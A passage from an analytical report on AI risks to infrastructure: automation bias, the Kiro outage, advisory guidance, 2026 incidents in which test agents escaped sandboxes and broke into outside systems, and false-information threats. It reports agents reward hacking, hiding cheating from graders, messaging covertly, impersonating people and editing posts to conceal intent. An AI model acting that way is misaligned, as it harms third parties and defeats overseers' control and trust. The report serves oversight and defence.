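Warnings from an accurate system can also be mostly false. Suppose a utility has 10,000 transformers, of which 10 are about to fail. An AI system that detects 99% of the failing ones and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones will produce about 110 warnings, of which only 10 are real. Staff who find nothing wrong ten times out of eleven may stop taking the warnings seriously. For this reason, the 2025 principles tell operators to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real faults they expect.

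#### Trust and lost skill

Automation bias is people's tendency to trust an automated system's output over other evidence. It can lead an operator to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. It often develops from sensible behaviour, since checking a system that is nearly always right seems like a waste of time.

Operators who rarely do a job themselves also get worse at it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate, including taking over when the machine fails. Operators must then handle an abnormal situation that the automation could not, with little practice. They also have to monitor a process in which almost nothing happens, which people cannot do well for long. Bainbridge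 concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

AI extends this problem from physical skills to judgement. Older automation could hold the level in a tank at four metres, but a person still had to work out why the pumps were using more power than usual. If an AI adviser works that out instead, a new operator may never learn how to do it.

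#### Speed and shared models

An AI system that controls equipment directly can make a problem worse before anyone notices. Conventional automation can do this too, as when power plants in Spain disconnected within seconds in 2025. But engineers can usually calculate how a conventional protective device will respond to a given voltage. This is much harder for a model that has learned its behaviour from data.

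Utilities that share an AI model risk common-mode failure, in which they all make the same error at once. Suppose 20 utilities use separate AI advisers, each with a 1% chance of a serious error in a given hour. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 go wrong together is practically zero. If the utilities all use the same model with the same weather forecast, it could be close to 1%. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but neighbours can help a single utility that has misjudged demand, which they can't do if all 20 have misjudged it in the same direction.

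The utilities need not even buy the same product, because different suppliers may build on the same underlying model.

### An adviser that is right 99% of the time

To see how errors get through, suppose an AI adviser makes 1,000 recommendations a month, 10 of which are wrong. The operator catches nine out of ten errors in the recommendations he or she checks, and follows all unchecked recommendations.

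| Share of recommendations checked | Adviser's accuracy | Wrong recommendations caught | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 9 | 1 |
| 50% | 99% | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 99% | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| 10% | 90%, in unusual conditions | 9 | 91 |

An operator who checks 10% of the advice has about a 40% chance of finding no errors in a given month. A few such months in a row look like good evidence that the adviser has improved and encourage the operator to check even less, although the error rate has not changed. If a heatwave then reduces the adviser's accuracy to 90%, ten times as many errors get through.

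The utility may still have been right to install the adviser. If the operator working alone would have made 30 mistakes a month, even following the adviser blindly in normal conditions cuts that to 10. But the kind of mistake matters more than the number. Ordering ten spare parts too early does little harm relative to the time saved, while one recommendation to switch on a line that a crew is repairing could kill someone.

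California's outage reviews involve the same trade-off. The agents save staff time only if reviewers check less. Reviewers can reasonably concentrate on the requests the agents flag, but they are then most likely to miss errors in the requests the agents passed as normal. Other experts on Khuhro's panel recommended testing AI results against older methods and keeping people involved as a second line of defence. Thoroughly checking a few randomly chosen requests each night would also show how often the agents miss something.

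### Experiments on automation bias and lost skill

The best-known experiments on automation bias come from aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported a study in which students performed a simple simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that pointed out events needing a response. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid and had to watch the gauges themselves. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

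Students in a laboratory have less training than grid operators and much less to lose from a mistake, so these percentages probably overstate the problem in a control room. But experience does not remove the problem, since the same research group had also found both kinds of error among professional airline pilots in a simulator.

Some of the best recent evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found such growths fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else, such as a change in patients or workload, may explain part of the fall.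 If AI did cause it, people who learned to work without AI can lose skill within months, long before they retire.

These doctors still did many examinations without AI. An operator whose alarm tool is always on would get even less practice, and might not notice the loss of skill until the tool failed.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

AI tools already make software changes directly to working systems. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and a system that customers used went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*.

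Amazon disputed this account and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, Amazon added that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon also called it a coincidence that AI was involved, and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

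The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. The newspaper describes Kiro deleting the environment, and Amazon explains why Kiro was able to. As Amazon argues, a person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake. But a company that gives an agent an engineer's permissions also relies on it to judge, as an engineer would, when to stop and ask.

The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that, according to employees, engineers had not needed a second person's approval for the changes, though they normally would. Amazon has since made such reviews mandatory for access to live systems, a sensible precaution whether the AI or the engineer was at fault.

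The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that the outage had affected its cloud services "entirely false".

The Kiro outage was far smaller than the one in October 2025, when ordinary automation at Amazon disrupted banks and government websites for about 15 hours. It also doesn't show how often AI tools cause faults in power, water or transport. A similar mistake at a utility might never be publicly identified as an AI failure. New York's regulators needed a formal order in September 2026 to learn which AI systems their utilities run, and companies told researchers in 2024 that they were unsure what counts as an AI incident.

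### What official guidance recommends

The December 2025 principles advise owners to consider first whether they need AI, and to prefer an established method if it does the job. The rest of the advice addresses most of the ways AI could weaken control.

| Problem | What the December 2025 principles recommend |
|---|---|
| Conditions change | Set safe operating limits, watch for drift, and keep testing and updating models |
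| The AI gives wrong advice | Check it against other sensors; keep language models out of safety decisions |
| Staff trust it too much or lose skills | Train them to question its output and to run the plant without it |
| It acts too quickly | Limit its active control of equipment unless a person is involved |
| It fails or the supplier withdraws it | Keep the ability to switch AI features off and return to ordinary automation or manual control |

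The agencies' strongest warning is about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and that it can produce plausible but false information that misleads operators.

The agencies also prefer that plants send data out to an AI system without giving the system permanent access to the control network. A maintenance model that only reads exported data may recommend the wrong repair, but it cannot open a valve. This setup also prevents hackers from using the AI to get into the plant.

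The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand partners. The agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. One of their reasons is that an agent may achieve a goal in a way that nobody wanted. For example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.

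In another of their examples, a company gives an agent wide permissions so that it can install updates. A malicious employee asks it to install a security update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying records that investigators may need. When several agents work together, one may also accept another's invented output as fact, and the process can move faster than people can monitor it.

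The agencies therefore recommend giving each agent as few permissions as possible, requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, and making changes reversible. They also say an agent that is unsure should stop and ask a person. According to ASIS International, a security professionals' association, the guidance concludes that organisations should put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains". Several of these measures would have made the Kiro outage less likely or shorter.

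It is hard to decide which uses of agents are "low-risk". The agencies note that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence. California's agents only advise, but a reviewer who relied on a bad analysis could still approve the shutdown of a line that the grid needs the next day. Utilities would do better to judge the risk by the worst result of following the advice than by whether the AI can access the controls itself.

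Human approval also protects a plant only if the person actually checks the recommendations. In the worked example, an operator who checks 10% of them still approves nearly all of them, including about nine wrong ones each month. Utilities could measure how well operators check by inserting deliberate errors into an adviser's output during simulator training and counting how many the operators catch. They could also switch the adviser off for some shifts, but only when the grid is stable.

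Both documents are advisory, so utilities can ignore them. The 2025 principles call for logs that distinguish an AI system's actions from those of people and other machines, but Wilden's expert doubts that most utilities could reconstruct what their AI did. Regulators can make the security agencies' recommendations mandatory. New York's commission plans to assess utilities' AI procedures against accepted standards and use the results to decide whether to write new rules.

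## AI agents that act beyond their instructions

Amazon's coding agent had permission to change the system it deleted. In 2026, other AI agents entered or altered the computers of organisations uninvolved in their tasks, without being told to. The argument that this endangers infrastructure is that agents pursue goals in ways their makers did not intend, they can act on outside systems, some of those systems are critical, and people may notice too late. The year's incidents leave little doubt that agents use unintended methods and can act on outside systems, and people often noticed weeks or months late, but the evidence that such agents endanger critical equipment is much weaker.

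Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this conduct "genie behavior", likening the agent to a genie that grants a wish by means the wisher did not intend.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release. It ran them as agents in a test environment that should have kept them off the internet, and switched off the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent had to work out how to exploit a flaw in a piece of software.

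According to OpenAI's technical report, agents looked for the answers instead. From 8 July they got out of the test environment and onto the internet, where they inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. They found publicly visible login details online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the computers that run Hugging Face's live service. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of one group of machines. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions.

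Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by "an autonomous AI agent" on 16 July without knowing whose agent it was, and said it had reported the matter to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about agents inside its own network, and a day later it connected the alert to the attack on Hugging Face.

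OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. In May, an agent that needed files from the internet tried to get them by breaking through a shared internal service, and other agents began leaving one another notes on that service. Some agents reached the internet that month, and a team at OpenAI saw them do it. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to agents that were using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. Within a day, agents had found another way to exchange messages and get out.

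OpenAI attributes the behavior to impossible tasks, agents that rarely gave up, and messages that drew in other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Training had also encouraged this conduct. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an agent gets full marks through a shortcut the grader misses, training makes that shortcut more likely. Researchers call taking such shortcuts reward hacking. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy it instead and received the reward. In a later review, OpenAI found that agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on.

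### Disclosures by Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July. The models were looking for a piece of data hidden on a fictional company's network. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

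The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs, its written reasoning eventually identified the company as real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose login details the model then used to go further. Its reasoning had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but concluded that the setting was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.
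- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). That explanation is fair for a model that had false information about where it was, but it excuses Opus 4.7 much less. Anthropic also suggests that newer models may respond better, but warns that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish this. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner.

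In the British case, the testers had deliberately left the internet connection on. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, then posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm. The activity began on 25 July. Security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within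 an hour.

The institute blames its own open connection, the difficulty of the task and the agent's persistence. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also behaved this way in runs where they had everything they needed. The institute can't yet say when the agent treated its actions as real. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes reasoning in which the agent first ruled out real-world harm as "completely off the table" and later described the consequences as "genuine" while continuing the attack.

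AISI had some warning from an earlier test, which a mistake had made impossible to complete. During that test, the institute caught a model running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems.

### The Medicare data portal

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent tasked with researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It had already tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another Australian health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament.

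The agent read non-public statistics, lists of files and parts of the portal's programs, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that "there were blocks" but that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers and took actions the company did not intend.

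OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of old agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company attributed the delay between finding the breach and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts". It emailed an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion.

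This case is harder to attribute to the nature of the test, because the agent was assigned research, not hacking. An office worker might give an agent a similar task.

### Anthropic's October report

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed milder cases from its tests and its staff's use of Claude. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a model that ran commands on a university's server after the university's analysis tool returned an error, and another that submitted a real government form when it could not use the practice copy. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic called most of the cases persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and judged the effects minimal.

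In the oddest case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, the model was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved homicide. It filled in the tip form, writing that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone.

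The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 8 October, according to @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

### How long it took to notice

| Incident | System affected | Known harm | Time until the developer or tester noticed | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
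| OpenAI agents, July | Hugging Face's live service | Private code and some data copied | 8 days after they entered the live service | Impossible tasks, persistence, messages between agents |
| Claude models, from April | Three organisations | Login details and data taken | About three months for the earliest | Test wrongly connected to the internet |
| AI Security Institute's tests, July | A public software project and its maintainers | None found | About 3 days | Persistence, hard or faulty tasks, open connection |
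| OpenAI agent, June | Medicare statistics portal | Non-public statistics and files read | Up to 54 days | Unintended actions while looking up answers |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, July | Philadelphia police tip site | One false tip, caught as spam | 72 days | Sample text; no ban on submitting forms |

Hugging Face was unusual in detecting the intruder. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything, and neither had the Australian government. Developers found most of these cases by reviewing stored transcripts, so there are probably others that nobody has found. A utility whose systems an agent had entered would not have those transcripts to search.

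Detection at OpenAI has since become much faster. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model in training reached the internet in September, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents got out, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the system with that incident in mind, so a new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that, in tests of models before release, several of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening.

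### From websites to waterworks

The agents in these incidents reached websites, databases and code, but no operator lost control of a physical process. Medicare is an essential service, but people could still see a doctor if its statistics portal failed.

The agents chose these targets because they seemed to hold an answer, not because they were harmless. Such targets usually store data, but an agent with a question about reservoir levels might find the answer on a controller that a small utility has left on the internet with its factory password. Claude entered three organisations using only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Reading a controller's data does no damage, but changing a setting to get the reading could.

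No one knows how often this might happen. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The rate evidently depends heavily on the task and the setting. Neither figure describes the products the public uses, which have safeguards that these tests left out. But people now run so many agents that even a rate of one in a million would produce incidents regularly.

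### Faulty tests, or AI that escapes control?

Developers mostly attribute the incidents to how they ran their tests. They set impossible tasks, left connections open, gave models false information and removed the usual safeguards. In OpenAI's follow-up tests, restoring the software and standing instructions of its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. Anthropic saw no sign of a model "pursuing a goal of its own". On this explanation, the agents were trying too persistently to solve problems in badly built tests, and better tests would prevent most such incidents.

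Others see early signs of AI escaping human control. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* argues that better testing won't be enough, because models in ordinary use have internet access and some customers get versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's findings lend this concern some support. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents increased sharply during training. Models also tried to tamper with their records to hide cheating from automated graders, although OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers.

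In one of six cases that OpenAI published in September, an unreleased model in training produced instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The instructions included the line "You do not answer to corporations or governments." A model trained on a great deal of science fiction can write a line like this without having any plan to act on it. OpenAI cautioned that single cases do not show how common such behaviour is.

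The two camps largely agree about what happened but disagree about whether the cause will go away once developers fix their tests. The evidence favours those who think it will not. The Medicare agent was doing research, some of Anthropic's October cases came from everyday use by its staff, and the British agents misbehaved even when they had correct instructions. If training rewards agents for getting round obstacles, they will do so outside tests as well.

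Calling these incidents escapes still overstates them, because people regained control every time. The AI Security Institute took an hour to do so. OpenAI had more difficulty. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found keys left over from the earlier break-ins and used them to regain administrator access to a service inside the company's network. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all work with the research model behind most of the activity. Anthropic found no case of Claude trying to copy itself out of a test. The incidents are good evidence of persistence, which training strengthens, but weak evidence that AI wants to be free of its makers.

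An agent's intent matters less to the engineers at a power station than to forecasters, because an agent that changes a setting to finish a spreadsheet can do as much damage as one that intends harm.

### Pauses and cut-off connections

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The model that reached the internet on 20 September prompted a broader halt, in which OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

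OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. Anthropic went further in one respect by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company had already built a filter that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the action runs. The AI Security Institute still allows internet access, but its testers must now justify each use.

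Cutting an agent's internet connection during testing makes the test less realistic, so the developer may learn less about how the agent will behave once customers connect it. The measure also protects outsiders only during development.

### Who must report an incident

OpenAI released its September cases with a framework for deciding which incidents to publish. The framework came after Reuters reported that company officials had known about agents taking over a dormant German wiki and had chosen not to disclose it. Staff can now flag a case, and senior safety leaders decide whether to investigate. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI hopes other developers will adopt similar standards and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. The framework is an improvement, but the company still judges its own conduct.

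Trump administration officials said on the day of Anthropic's October report that AI companies must now notify affected parties (*Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, The Business Times). The White House statement came from the Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development and safety. Australia set up a taskforce to examine whether OpenAI broke the law and whether the law is adequate. Its government may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wants governments to consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion first. Prosecutors might struggle to apply them, since nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the break-in.

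OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta argued for maintaining the pace. President Trump dismissed warnings of an existential threat.

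### Emergency plans

Developers have taken the most concrete emergency measures so far. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so each project does not need its own off switch. Under rules OpenAI described in August, the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a sign of trouble. Staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes.

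Together, those targets allow about an hour between the first sign and the stop. That would have been more than enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took days, but it would be too long against intruders as fast as the AI models in Booz Allen's mock factory. The Control Room also has no power over a model that somebody has downloaded and runs elsewhere. Stopping such a model would require cooperation from the computers' owners or their internet providers.

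National security bodies have mostly issued warnings. Three days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about it for small businesses, large organisations and infrastructure operators, and government. The agent had already accessed the Medicare portal by then, but neither the directorate nor anyone else in the Australian government knew.

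An infrastructure operator cannot count on the developer to notice first when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. Disconnecting the plant and running it by hand would help against a research agent that has strayed from its task as well as against a spy. The operator also needs to give developers a way to reach someone who can act at once. OpenAI's email to Services Australia arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning, and the agency's cyber team didn't open it until Friday afternoon.

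## False information that disrupts infrastructure

A false report can disrupt a service without the access to computer systems that hackers and stray AI agents need. Operators may shut the service down to be safe, or customers may all react at once and overload it. False readings inside a control system can also cause equipment to respond wrongly and mislead the people who monitor it. All of these could do serious damage, but the known harm so far is modest, and much of it did not involve AI. Real outages also produce false rumours, as Americans found in November 2026.

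### A fake picture stops trains

A magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook north-west England on the night of 3 December 2025. A picture then spread on social media that seemed to show Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster, on the West Coast Main Line, partly collapsed. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, learned of the picture at about 12.30 a.m., stopped trains over the bridge and sent staff to inspect it. They found no damage, and the line fully reopened at around 2 a.m. LBC reported that 32 passenger and freight services ran late, with effects as far away as Scotland.

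Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025) reproduces transport minister Lord Hendy's account of how Network Rail checks such reports. Network Rail treated the picture like a phone call from a member of the public. Its response teams warn or stop trains and send someone to look, while colleagues compare the report with information from drivers, cameras and sensors on the structure.

Network Rail told the BBC that hoaxes like this come "at a cost to the taxpayer", but does not appear to have published a figure. The rail expert Tony Miles thought very few passengers had noticed, because the trains at that hour were mostly freight and sleeper services, which can make up lost time. He was more concerned about the inspection team, whose other work might suffer for days. *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that two weeks later nobody had verified where the picture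 came from and no formal investigation had begun. The use of AI is therefore strongly suspected but not established.

Network Rail was right to stop the trains. If a 90-minute closure costs £20,000 and sending a train onto a broken bridge would cost £100 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of real damage is above one in 5,000. A plausible photograph taken just after an earthquake easily raises the chance above that level. A hoaxer can exploit this caution with almost any believable picture.

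Hoaxes have disrupted infrastructure for decades, as when bomb threats stop trains. AI lets someone with no image-editing skill produce a fake picture of damage to a particular bridge within hours of an earthquake, and could let one person do the same for 20 bridges in a night. That many reports would soon overstretch inspection crews, and staff who had already checked 19 fakes might respond slowly to a twentieth report that could be real. Cameras and sensors on the bridges would help most, because they let operators check each report with less effort without being less careful.

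### False messages that change demand

The power lines that supply a city's homes come closest to their capacity in the evening. *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli et al., 2020) simulates what would happen if Londoners received fake messages offering cheap electricity during peak hours. People who believed the offer would add to the peak by running appliances and charging electric cars. In the simulation, any line whose load rises more than 10% above its normal peak switches off, and every home it supplies loses power.

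The outcome depends on the follow-through rate, the share of all residents who do what the message suggests. To estimate it, the researchers showed 5,124 people a message promising half-price electricity from 8 to 10 p.m. and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to use the offer and to forward it. Since people may exaggerate, the researchers converted the answers into probabilities in three ways. An answer of 5 meant a 50% chance in the most generous version and 12.5% in the strictest.

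They then simulated sending the message to between 10% and 30% of a network of a million people, each of whom might forward it to up to three friends. The follow-through rate was between 3.2% and 26.8%. When 30% of people received the message directly and 15% of residents had electric cars, the rate was between 9.4% and 26.8%, and the share of residents who lost power ranged from 5.6% to 100%, a citywide blackout.

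The results are even more sensitive to how much spare capacity the lines have. The table shows what happens when 17% of people follow the message and 20% have electric cars.

| Extra load a line can carry above its normal peak | Residents who lose power |
|---|---|
| 10% | 35.4% |
| 15% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 1.4% |

Several of the assumptions favour the attacker. The real layout of London's grid is secret, so Raman and colleagues built their own from street maps, treating every building as a household and every line as heavily loaded. Real cables take time to overheat, so they can often survive a short overload. The respondents came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and some who said they would do the laundry at eight might not actually do it. An attacker would also have to reach about 2.7 million of London's nine million people without a phone company blocking the messages. However,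 people might share the offer with hundreds of followers instead of three friends, which would raise the rate.

AI would add little to this plan, because anyone can write a two-line discount offer. The utility's investment in capacity matters more. Raman and colleagues found that if the grid was not upgraded between 2020 and 2025, a follow-through rate of 5% could black out the whole grid. If the utility had instead built enough capacity for the electric cars expected by 2030, fewer than 20% of residents would lose power even if everyone followed the message.

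Nobody appears to have tried to exhaust a supply by using false information to set off a rush of demand. The clearest evidence that such a rush can exhaust a supply comes from true news. In May 2021, the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast, shut it for several days after a ransomware attack. Motorists hurried to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry, including many in Florida, even though the state gets most of its fuel by sea.

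#### Bank runs

Rumours are especially dangerous to banks because a false rumour that a bank is failing can cause it to fail. A bank lends out most of what its customers deposit, so even a healthy one cannot repay everybody at once. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 that a customer who merely expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first. Deposit insurance removes most of that reason for customers whose deposits are within the insured limit.

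In May 2019, false WhatsApp messages claimed that Britain's Metro Bank was about to fail, and worried customers queued at some of its London branches. The bank survived and raised new capital that week. It had disclosed a serious accounting error a few months earlier, which made the rumour easier to believe. Silicon Valley Bank in California failed in March 2023 after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Alarm spread quickly online and in private messages, but the bank had lost a great deal of money on its bonds, and insurance did not cover most of its deposits. Because customers had real reasons to worry, the run is good evidence of how fast alarm can spread but poor evidence of the harm false information can do.

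AI had no known part in either case. In 2025 Say No to Disinfo, a British research group, and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed bank customers AI-generated posts warning that their money was unsafe. A third said they were extremely likely to move it, and another 27% said they were somewhat likely to. As in the London survey, these answers may overstate what people would do, since moving money takes more effort than answering a question.

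*Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an anonymous cryptocurrency account that told its followers they would wake on 17 November 2026 to find "their bank accounts will be at $0.00". Several banks had real or reported faults the day before, which made panic more likely, but no bank run appears to have followed.

#### The Pentagon picture

On 22 May 2023, an apparently AI-generated picture of black smoke near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, partly through an account posing as Bloomberg News. US stock prices fell by a fraction of one percent and recovered within minutes. The local fire department confirmed that morning there had been no explosion.

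A false message with no picture had moved markets more ten years earlier, in April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. Large American companies briefly lost about $136 billion in market value. Two cases are not conclusive, but they suggest that traders react more to a trusted sender than to a convincing image. If so, securing the accounts of news agencies and governments may protect markets more than detecting fake images would.

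### False readings inside the control system

The controller of a single water tank has to rely on its depth sensor, but a power grid has thousands of meters, and a program called a state estimator checks their readings against one another. It collects slightly inaccurate readings of power and voltage from across the network and calculates the condition of the grid that fits them best. Operators use the result to judge which lines are close to their limits.

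The program can detect a faulty meter because physical laws connect the readings. Suppose one line brings 100 megawatts into a junction and two others carry away 60 and 40. If the meter on the last line breaks and reads 80, the readings show 140 megawatts leaving the junction but only 100 entering. The program compares each reading with the value predicted by its best estimate of the whole system. If the difference, called a residual, is large, the program marks the reading as suspect and can discard it and estimate again.

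In 2009 the computer scientists Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that false readings can pass this check, because it tests only whether the readings agree with one another. If the false readings together describe a physically possible state of the grid, the residuals stay small and no alarm sounds. Operators could then believe that an overloaded line was safe, or disconnect customers for no reason.

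Liu and colleagues demonstrated this in simulations of standard test networks. To attack a real grid, someone would need detailed knowledge of its layout, which changes whenever operators switch a line, and simultaneous control of the right meters. AI might help an attacker study stolen plans, but the attacker would still need access to the meters.

Later research found that utilities do not need to secure every meter. At least in the simplified grid that the researchers modelled, protecting a carefully chosen group prevents attackers from making false readings consistent with one another. Utilities can also authenticate readings so that nobody can alter them in transit, install precisely timed sensors that report separately, and compare the estimate with forecasts and recent history. An operator can telephone someone at the substation, but this works only if the operator believes the answer.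 As FirstEnergy's staff showed in 2003, operators may disbelieve what they are told.

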